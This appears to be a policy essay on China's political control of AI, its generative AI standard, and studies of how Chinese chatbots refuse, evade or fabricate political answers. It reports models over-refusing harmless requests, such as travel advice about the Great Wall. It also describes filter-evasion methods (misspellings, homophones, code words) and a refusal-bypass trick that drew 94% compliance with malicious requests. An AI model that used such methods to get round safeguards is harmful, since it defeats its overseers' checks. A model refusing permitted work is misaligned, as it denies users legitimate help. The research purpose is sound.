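# Political control of AI in authoritarian states and what it means for the race argument

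## The race argument and how political control enters it

The race argument in AI policy is that a country, usually the United States, should not slow its AI development because a rival, usually China, would then take the lead. China is an authoritarian state, where people cannot remove their rulers in free elections and the rulers restrict the press and political speech. These restrictions extend to AI, so Chinese chatbots have to stay within the Communist Party's political limits. People who agree on these facts disagree about whether they weaken or strengthen the race argument.

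Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Peter Welch, who favoured a new federal agency for AI, asked what perils might come with it. Altman answered that one was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He still supported regulation, and had asked earlier in the hearing for an agency that would license the most capable models and could take the licence away.

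By May 2025 his emphasis had shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators the American lead over China was "not a huge amount of time", and that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In September 2026 several chief executives of AI companies were asking for a slowdown, which China called a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. This time a politician made the race argument. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China".

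The race argument is older than ChatGPT. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting work such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The argument should be checked because companies with something to gain have made it for years, though their interest doesn't show that it is false.

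### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival is close behind us, or level.
2. The rival will not slow down if we do.
3. The rival's lead would be worse than ours.
4. So we must not slow down.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, estimated in May that the top American systems were at least several months ahead. These figures can both be true, since a small difference in scores may take months to close. The lead in months matters more for premise 1, because a country can pause for a year and stay in front if it leads by three years but not if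 it leads by three months.

The second premise, about what China would do if America slowed down, is untested, and the available evidence shows only China's current attitude. Hajdari found no sign in July 2026 that Beijing wanted to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "Development is paramount". But nobody has yet offered a deal to the people making such statements. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before US-China talks in September 2026 that a joint slowdown would require shared self-interest but not trust. Transformer questions whether China is running the same race at all. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does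 not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level or better AI that American companies say they are pursuing.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for premise 3. The company argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could remove that dependence and make repression cheaper and more thorough. It adds that the country with the best models would gain a military advantage. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls it "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression taking root around the world. He compares the idea to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic.

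Someone who accepts all three premises can still resist the conclusion, because a country can also protect its lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic proposes doing this through tighter export controls on advanced chips and a crackdown on Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It thinks these measures together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also warns that companies in a close race would feel pressure to skip safety work. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer.

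### Where political control enters

Political control of AI bears on this argument in three places, and it helps to give each link a name.

The slowing link bears on premise 1. Censorship may make Chinese models worse, slower to arrive, or more expensive to build. If so, China is further behind than it would otherwise be, and a democracy has more room to slow down. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a similar forecast in 2023.

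The stakes link connects political control to premise 3. If a government can make its developers build models that follow its political line, a world that relies on those models gets that line too. The government also gains another way to control what people at home can find out. On this view, censorship is part of what would make the rival's victory bad, and is therefore a reason to hurry.

Leakage, the spread of one country's restrictions into models built or used in other countries, also bears on premise 3. That premise is that their lead would be worse than ours. If American models pick up Chinese restrictions through the text they train on or the markets their makers want to enter, the two outcomes become more alike and the premise is weaker. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate in May 2025 that the winner would be the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted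 in the rest of the world", as Tech Policy Press reported. Anyone who agrees with him may instead see leakage through exported models as one more reason to win the race.

The slowing link and the stakes link work against each other. Let *p* be the amount by which a pause would raise the chance that the rival takes the lead, and let *D* be how much worse the rival's lead would be than ours. The expected harm from pausing is then *p* × *D*, to be weighed against whatever safety the pause adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year pause would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points if China had no censorship, but by only 10 if censorship holds its developers back. The slowing link then halves *p*. If censorship also makes a Chinese lead twice as bad, the expected harm from pausing is unchanged. If it makes the lead three times as bad, censorship strengthens the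 case for racing even though it slows the rival. Judging the net effect of censorship therefore requires estimates of both the slowing and the stakes.

### How developers build a language model, and where a government can step in

Building a chatbot begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next word. After each batch of predictions, software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model learns grammar, facts and common opinions from this text. A government can intervene directly by banning certain sources or making developers vet their pretraining data. A state that has censored its newspapers and websites for decades has also determined much of what a model can learn in that country's language, even if its rules never mention AI.

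A model fresh from pretraining can continue text but is not much use as an assistant until it goes through post-training. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. A model also acquires most of its habits of refusal during post-training. Altman described the process to the senators as telling the model "here are the values". The behaviour and values that developers, or the governments over them, want a model to have are its alignment target, and Altman thought that society and governments as a whole should set the bounds. At the same hearing, Senator Chris Coons complained that China was insisting that its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, which is one way for a government to set an alignment target.

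Finally, the developer can add a filter around the finished model. This separate software checks the user's question, the model's answer or web search results, and blocks what it catches. A government can demand that certain topics be blocked, and the developer can add a new one overnight without retraining the model.

Regulators may also test the finished product and leave the method to the developer. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese regulators auditing how models answer politically sensitive questions. A company can prepare for such an audit with cleaner data, more post-training, a stricter filter or a mix of these.

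The choice matters for all three links. An external filter doesn't change a model's parameters, so it should do little harm to the model's ability in mathematics or programming. The filter also stays on the developer's own servers. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, meaning they publish the parameters for others to run and retrain, and anyone who downloads such a model gets it without the company's filter. The downloaded model still has the gaps left by its pretraining data and the habits it learned in post-training, though further training can remove some of them. Ding mentions that Perplexity, an American AI search company, once offered a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with extra post-training to remove censorship.

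### Data quality, censorship and misuse safeguards

Governments and companies restrict models for different reasons but with much the same tools. Data-quality filtering removes spam, duplicates and errors from pretraining data because they make a model perform badly, and developers would want it under any government. Political censorship removes or steers material because of how it would affect those in power. Misuse safeguards stop a model from helping with serious harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

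A single rule can blur these purposes. Singer and Sheehan report that a draft Chinese regulation of April 2023 would have made developers ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all their training data and outputs. On its face, this is an extremely ambitious demand for data quality, but where the ruling party has the last word on what is true, developers have to read it as a political demand as well. The term "AI safety" can cause the same confusion. Singer and Sheehan note that until about 2022 it largely meant content control in China, and that senior academics began to press the case about catastrophic risks only later.

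A state can therefore control political output strictly while doing little to prevent misuse. Hajdari reports that Chinese models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but that many Chinese labs, short of computing power, have put raw capability ahead of extensive safety training. Anthropic cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round refusals. The American models used for comparison complied with 8%. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and so has a reason to quote this result, but it did not run the test. A government could also tighten both kinds of control. In one of the imagined futures in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Beijing extends its licensing of models to cover hacking ability as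 well as politically unacceptable output.

A refusal rate (the share of questions that a model declines to answer) means little unless we know what the questions were. Models may also refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI's models refused all adult content because the company could not reliably separate the harmful part, although he did not consider all of it harmful. A developer that fears punishment for a political slip has the same problem and more reason to be cautious.

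### What would count as evidence

China's best models are months behind America's, but this alone doesn't show that political control slows Chinese developers, because they also have fewer advanced chips, which Anthropic blames for the lag. Better evidence would come from a comparison in which only the political control differs, such as the same model before and after censorship training, or a company's releases before and after a rule changed. Evidence that control slows development would include controlled models doing worse at tasks with no political content, or coming out months late because of reviews. If the lag shrank while the rules stayed equally strict, that would count against any large effect. The rules also respond to the race. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese leaders loosen control when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong, and regulators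 did soften the draft of April 2023 after scholars and companies objected. If that pattern holds, any slowing may be temporary, because Beijing can relax the rules that cause it. Political control may also help some developers, since a state that watches its citizens closely may have useful data to share with the companies it favours.

Support for the stakes link requires evidence that a lead in AI enables harm that wouldn't happen otherwise. Examples would be repression that was impossible with weaker models, or foreign users adopting a government's version of events because its models are the best available. Bad behaviour by the Chinese state is not enough evidence by itself, because a government can run surveillance and censor chatbots with the second-best models, and in that case beating it to the best ones changes little. It also matters whether a controlled model refuses to answer or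 confidently gives a false answer, since a user can see a refusal and look elsewhere.

Leakage is easier to observe than to explain. An American model might give a more pro-government answer in Chinese than in English, which would suggest leakage. But texts in the two languages differ for many reasons, so a researcher would want to trace the answer to a source, such as state-coordinated media (news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication) in the pretraining data. Researchers can test an open-weight model by running it outside China, without its maker's external filter, and seeing which refusals and slanted answers remain. If retraining removes them cheaply and leaves the model's other abilities intact, then this kind of leakage is a minor problem that a careful company can fix, though companies that don't check will pass the restrictions on to their users.

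## What China's generative AI standard requires of developers

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate what chatbots offered to the Chinese public learn from and how they answer. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", use training data from lawful sources, and take effective measures to make that data truer, more accurate, more objective and more diverse. The April 2023 draft had required the data to be true, accurate, objective and diverse.

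Instructions this general are not much use to an engineer. The numbers are in a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, so in principle a company is free to ignore it. But the standard is meant to support the filing and testing of public chatbots, and meeting it is the obvious way for a company to show regulators that its product is acceptable.

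### What counts as illegal or unhealthy

An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks that developers should look for in training data and in the model's answers. Eight of them come under the heading of violating socialist core values:

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security or the national interest, or harming the country's image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
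- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

Developers in most countries also filter out some of this content, such as pornography and terrorist propaganda. The distinctively political items are very broad. Plenty of ordinary journalism could count as harming China's image, and the last item does not itself limit what it covers.

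The other 23 risks are less peculiar to China. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement and leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health. The last two concern the reliability of services such as medical advice or psychological counselling, and cover answers that are badly wrong or unhelpful. The rules on training data leave reliability out, so "illegal and unhealthy information" in those rules mainly means the other 29 risks.

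### Choosing and cleaning the data

Before collecting training data from a source, a developer must check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the developer must not collect from that source. After collecting, it must sample the data again and apply the same limit before training. It can check the samples by hand, with keyword searches, or with classifiers (models that sort text into categories). It must then filter all the remaining data.

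Appendix B of the standard describes how to check the result. A person must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be clean. Software must also check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. The manual threshold is presumably lower because people notice things that software misses. With a billion documents, the software would have to check 100 million and could flag up to 2 million of them without the developer failing.

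The keyword searches need a library of at least 10,000 terms, which the company should update every week. Each of the eight risks under socialist core values needs at least 200 terms and each kind of discrimination at least 100, but the standard sets no minimum for copyright or privacy. These minimums add up to 2,500 terms, so the company decides how to use the other 7,500.

In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) call the Chinese system "censorship by design". They cite the legal scholar Ge Chen, who reads the Interim Measures as requiring developers to exclude from training any data the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. The standard supports this reading of what the government wants, but it tolerates a fair amount of failure, since a developer still passes if a hand check of 4,000 items finds 160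 objectionable ones.

The standard also requires that any foreign data a developer needs be "reasonably combined" with domestic data, and that each language have several sources. Under Appendix B, inspectors check whether the proportion within each batch of training data is reasonable, and a developer with no foreign data passes automatically. "Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where a good deal of the world's less censored Chinese writing comes from. The rule therefore favours text that Chinese censors have already screened. Because the standard gives no ratio, a developer can't be sure how much foreign text is too much, and a regulator can decide afterwards.

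In 2024, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It had the same thresholds but also banned the use of any information that China blocks under its internet laws. On its face, this ruled out every page on a blocked website, even harmless ones. The 2025 standard has no such clause, but developers may still be barred from using blocked sites because a companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers pretraining data in more detail.

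### What one excluded site costs

Suppose a news site has 200,000 pages. The developer samples 1,000 of them and flags 62, or 6.2%. That is over the limit, so the developer cannot use any of the site. If the sample is representative, the developer gives up about 12,400 bad pages and 187,600 clean ones. Another site of the same size has 40 flagged pages in its sample, or 4%, which is 22 fewer than the first. The developer can filter out about 8,000 pages from this site and train on the other 192,000.

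The standard sets no sample size for this step, so the 1,000 is only an illustration. With a sample that small, a site can fail by chance. If 4.5% of its pages are illegal or unhealthy, a sample of 1,000 will contain more than 50 of them about one time in five. The site has to pass twice, before and after collection, so its chance of failing at least once is about 36%.

How much clean data a developer loses also depends on what it treats as one source, which under the standard can be a domain name, a data provider or an open training dataset. Suppose the site with 6.2% bad pages makes up 3% of a large open dataset, and only 1% of the rest of the dataset is bad. About 1.2% of the whole dataset is then bad, so if the developer counts the dataset as the source, it passes easily and the developer keeps the site's clean pages. Developers who want more data therefore have a reason to count this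 way.

There seems to be no public tally of how much text Chinese developers have dropped under the 5% rule. Most of it would be news, history, memoirs and political argument, so a model might learn less about modern China. The rule should hardly affect its programming and mathematics, because a collection of Python code or geometry problems contains almost nothing on the list. Copyright is the exception, since a site full of pirated mathematics textbooks could fail the 5% test even if it had no political content.

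Read literally, the rules on personal information could exclude more training data than the political rules. Before training on someone's personal information, a developer needs that person's consent or another legal ground. Under Appendix B, an inspector samples at least 4,000 random items, and even one that contains personal information without such a ground is a failure. Web text is full of names, and developers cannot contact everyone named. Democracies also have privacy and copyright laws, so the data that Chinese developers lose to regulation should not all be attributed to censorship.

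The Chinese government worries about a shortage of data, but not of news and history. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, translated both standards and a draft policy on industrial data, the *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial* (2026). In its introduction to the draft, CSET describes data as a growing bottleneck, particularly for AI that works in the physical world, such as robots. Data of this kind, such as recordings of a robot arm on a factory floor, is unlikely to conflict with socialist core values.

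### Training and testing the model

During training, the developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of its quality. It might collect questions that provoke bad answers, train the model on them and test it again. If it uses safety examples labelled by annotators, a reviewer must approve every one. For examples that teach ordinary skills, the developer need only check a sample from each batch by hand, but if the sample contains anything illegal or unhealthy, it must throw away the whole batch.

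The developer then tests the model with three sets of questions.

| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for checking by hand, 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500, covering socialist core values and discrimination | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
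| Whether the model answers what it should | 500, mostly about China | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% rule is stricter than it looks because the standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly out of the model, before any other processing. A company therefore can't pass by adding an external filter to a model that would otherwise fail, and has to change the model itself.

More surprisingly, the standard also limits refusals. A model may refuse only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal or unhealthy content. The bank of questions it must not refuse has to include at least 20 on each of a list of topics: China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refused whenever someone mentioned Chinese politics would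 therefore fail. A question about how the National People's Congress works belongs in this bank, while a request for a leaflet calling for its overthrow belongs with the questions the model should refuse. The standard gives no guidance on a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so the company has to decide.

The model must answer questions about China's system and history, but its answers must not harm the country's image. Developers can most easily meet both requirements by training the model to give the official account. Researchers have measured how often Chinese chatbots refuse in practice.

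Companies write their own test questions and should update them every month. Under TC260-003, they could also carry out the assessment themselves if the people responsible for the company, its safety work and its legal compliance signed the report. Because companies can make their own tests easy, the pass marks are better evidence of what regulators want than of how the models behave.

Most of these numbers have also become less binding. The pass marks were requirements in the 2024 document. The 2025 standard puts the 5% limit for sources and the 90% mark for answers in its main text, but the rest are in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference".

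Once the chatbot is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering illegal or unhealthy material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets the company set its own limit.

### Which services must be filed

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning one that could sway public opinion or get people to act together, as a general chatbot clearly could. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" in which the company files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and the service with the CAC's provincial branch. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed just has to register locally.

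By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The pace has risen every year. Singer and Sheehan give 64 filings for 2023 and 238 for 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 446 for 2025 and a total of 748 by year's end, which leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026. The filing requirement evidently does not keep most products off the market, but we can't tell from these totals whether it slows developers down, because they don't include how long each application took or how many the CAC turned away.

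The exemptions matter at least as much for the race argument. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A lab can train a model with no political restrictions, use it to write code and run experiments, and file only the version it sells at home. The rules also seem to exempt a model offered only to foreigners. So the requirements largely do not apply to the research that a lead in AI might depend on. But a company may not want to pay for two versions, and one that plans to sell its model in China has good reason to clean the data from the start, because pretraining is expensive to repeat.

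### Audits and campaigns

Not much is public about how the CAC audits models. Under the Interim Measures, companies must explain to inspectors where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. Appendix B of the standard suggests that inspectors might read a lot of company records and ask the model some questions. Singer and Sheehan think that the CAC, whose audits concentrate on politically sensitive questions, has grown confident that companies can control their models' answers. They also suggest that it may worry less about chatbots than about social media, since only one person sees a chatbot's slip about Taiwan, while a post can reach millions.

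In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and companies that had skipped the filing process were among its main targets, according to China Daily's *China announces nationwide campaign against AI misuse*. Jiang (2025) reported in *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* that the CAC had dealt with that many violations within two months. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* reports, for example, that the CAC's Shanghai branch penalised three apps that had not completed the process, and that its Zhejiang branch made app stores remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment. The campaign also covered training data, but the concern there was copyright, privacy and consent. The campaign's main effect was to make filing harder to avoid,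 and it left the political requirements unchanged.

A second campaign, in 2026, focused more on the models themselves. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the CAC's own account, reported in July that regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and taken down nine open-source datasets. Regulators in Zhejiang told companies to fix problems with their training data and with how their models reviewed content. DeepSeek added software to check for anomalies during data collection and preparation, to stop outsiders from planting malicious samples, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, so the campaign covered misuse safeguards as well as political control. The CAC didn't break the 14,000 products down by offence, so it is impossible to tell how many were targeted for political answers.

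### Doubts about enforcement

In the introduction to its translation of the 2025 standard, CSET writes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models. Just before this, it mentions the more detailed requirements on personal information and copyright, which are the ones a company would find hardest to follow to the letter. The doubt applies less to the political rules, because the CAC has concentrated its audits on them and can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections.

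DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business are also listed among the standard's drafting organisations, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Baidu and Alibaba had worked on the 2024 version too, but DeepSeek was new. These companies could have objected to any threshold that would have seriously harmed them, so they probably found the final numbers acceptable. A small company might find the same rules harder, because it needs people to update keywords every week and test questions every month, however few users it has. Judging whether this burden contributes to China's lag would require evidence about the lag itself.

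### How control loosens and tightens

Singer and Sheehan base their theory that China tightens control over AI as its confidence grows on four periods of AI policy. From 2017 to early 2020, the government saw China as catching up, so it spent heavily on AI and regulated it little. It then cracked down on its technology companies when they led the world in facial recognition and the economy was recovering from the first lockdowns. It fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, some too vague to enforce, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

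The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended that period. Chinese AI was suddenly behind, and economic growth had fallen to 3.1%. The government softened its draft rules for generative AI, gave the National Development and Reform Commission, its economic planning agency, a larger role in AI policy, and put off a comprehensive AI law. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan published an analysis titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and someone of the same name is among the main drafters of both standards. The fourth period began with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. China's leaders were now confident about the technology, but the economy was still weak, so Singer and Sheehan, writing that July, could not tell which way policy would go.

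Regulators issued the 2025 standard in April, three months after DeepSeek-R1, but they kept the old thresholds and made most of them optional, which doesn't fit a simple story of renewed control. They left out the ban on blocked information, the rule that companies building on someone else's model must use one that has been through filing, and the duty to guide the model towards "positive" content. They also left out an instruction for companies to watch for AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of AI to make biological weapons. The timing may explain some of this, because a draft was already out in May 2024, when China still considered itself behind. Enforcement grew after DeepSeek-R1, as the theory would predict, but so did the number of AI products to police.

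China has continued to issue AI rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, lists interim measures that took effect in July 2026 for human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The same issue reports that the National Development and Reform Commission wants to speed up work on an AI law, which the government put off when it felt behind. In November the CAC was still filing services under the Interim Measures of 2023. A law that made the reference numbers in Appendix B binding would be much better evidence of tightening than anything in the 2025 standard.

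## How Chinese chatbots answer political questions

Chinese companies write the tests their own chatbots must pass, so the most useful evidence of how the chatbots behave comes from outsiders. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, tested in 2023, and DeepSeek, tested in 2025. The American ones were three GPT models from OpenAI and two versions of Meta's Llama 2.

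The questions covered events about which Chinese censors had deleted social media posts, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and subjects whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Because chatbots' answers vary, Pan and Xu asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations (somewhat fewer for Ernie Bot).

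BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some of the refused questions had little to do with politics. For example, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. The rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 22% for DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan's rate was similar to GPT's even though it refused most of the questions and so had fewer chances to be wrong. If the rates are shares of all responses, about a fifth of the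 answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate, as were about a third of DeepSeek's.

These answers went wrong in different ways. Some disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Other answers were evasive. Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking websites. Still others contained fabrications, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

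The fabrication may not be deliberate. Pan and Xu note that a model can also invent things because it learned very little about the subject, and censors have had decades to remove Liu from the Chinese web.

### Missing data or deliberate restriction

Pan and Xu made three comparisons to find out whether gaps in the training data could explain the results. First, they asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text caused the refusals, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English. Every model refused less often in English, but the difference between the languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is decent but not conclusive evidence against the training-data explanation, because models carry knowledge from one language to another, and one trained mostly on censored Chinese text might lack the same knowledge in English.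 They also counted some short replies containing "I don't know" as refusals, so a small part of the refusal rate could reflect missing knowledge.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about topics that people in China can discuss openly. Worse technology or different customers are therefore unlikely to explain the refusals, since those should affect all topics. The smaller gap is only weak evidence against missing data as an explanation, because censors specifically delete sensitive material.

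The last comparison was over time. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and it refused to answer far less often than the Chinese models released afterwards. American models hardly changed over the same period. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it was less censored.

Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. The study is also dated, since three of the four Chinese models are from 2023. They sent their questions through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model. Companies may run their own filters there, so a refusal could have come from the model or from a filter.

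Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, dealt with the problem of missing data more neatly by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. The same request might concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. Four Chinese models, among them Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Missing data is a poor explanation for this, because a model can draft a petition without knowing about a suppressed event.

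The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research found the same priority on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed anything that might bring people together. Liu and colleagues' broader comparison of Chinese and American models provides much weaker evidence. The gap in refusals was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

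### Filters around the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they sent 80 sensitive queries to five Chinese chatbot services in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of the mainland) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). They repeated each test five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers, so they could see text that a service had sent and then hidden from the user.

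An input filter may reject a query before it reaches the model. If the query passes and the service searches the web, a filter can end the conversation during the search or after the results arrive. Otherwise, the service sends the answer to the user in small pieces while an output filter scans it. If the filter detects prohibited content, a warning replaces the text already on the screen.

When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek wrote the German broadcaster DW a 662-word answer in English on Taiwan's status and deleted it seconds later.

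| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where it blocked most often |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

All five companies operate under the same rules, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many queries as ByteDance's Doubao. The input filters were very consistent, and in four of the services they blocked the same queries in all five runs. The output filters were erratic because the answers varied. Of the 349 queries that set off an output filter at least once, only 29 did so every time.

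Companies need these filters because training makes an answer more or less likely but rarely guarantees it. For example, Qwen gave inconsistent answers about Qin Gang, the foreign minister whom China removed in 2023. In one of five runs, its answer was that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, its answer was that he had been dismissed, and it included the reported reasons. A company that has to answer to the internet regulator can hardly rely on a model that gives the official version only one time in five. A model can also pass the official test and still give some unsafe answers, because the pass mark for safe answers is only 90%.

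Web search makes censorship harder for the company, because a search can fetch forbidden material when a user asks a question, even if the company has cleaned its training data perfectly. Ablove and colleagues found that the services' search results included pages from Wikipedia and the New York Times, both of which the Great Firewall blocks.

In these services, filters caused far more refusals than the models did. The filters on Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek blocked 1,118 times in 3,600 tests. Across all five services and 6,000 tests, Ablove and colleagues list only 57 refusals that came from the model itself. This comparison somewhat understates the models' tendency to refuse, because input filters often blocked a question before it reached the model. Still, testing a Chinese model through its app largely measures the filter.

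The filters are also easy to bypass. Ablove and colleagues got every blocked query past the input and output filters by misspelling sensitive words, replacing Chinese characters with homophones, or asking the model to use code words in its answer. The models then gave relevant answers, so the filters were often blocking subjects that the models could discuss.

### What a downloaded model still does

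*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek combined filters in its official app with post-training that restricts the model itself. Because of that post-training, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 doesn't answer political questions freely even when someone downloads it and runs it without the app's filters.

The remaining censorship probably comes from training after pretraining. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. DeepSeek built both models from the same pretrained model, so their pretraining data can't account for the difference. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the difference is too large for that to be the only reason.

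Censorship that remains in a model after it is downloaded often takes the form of a confident answer. For *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) ran small open-weight models on his own equipment and had people rate 128 of their answers to sensitive questions in Chinese. The Party's framing appeared in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. It appeared in none of the answers from GLM-4-9B, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 88% of that model's answers were accurate.

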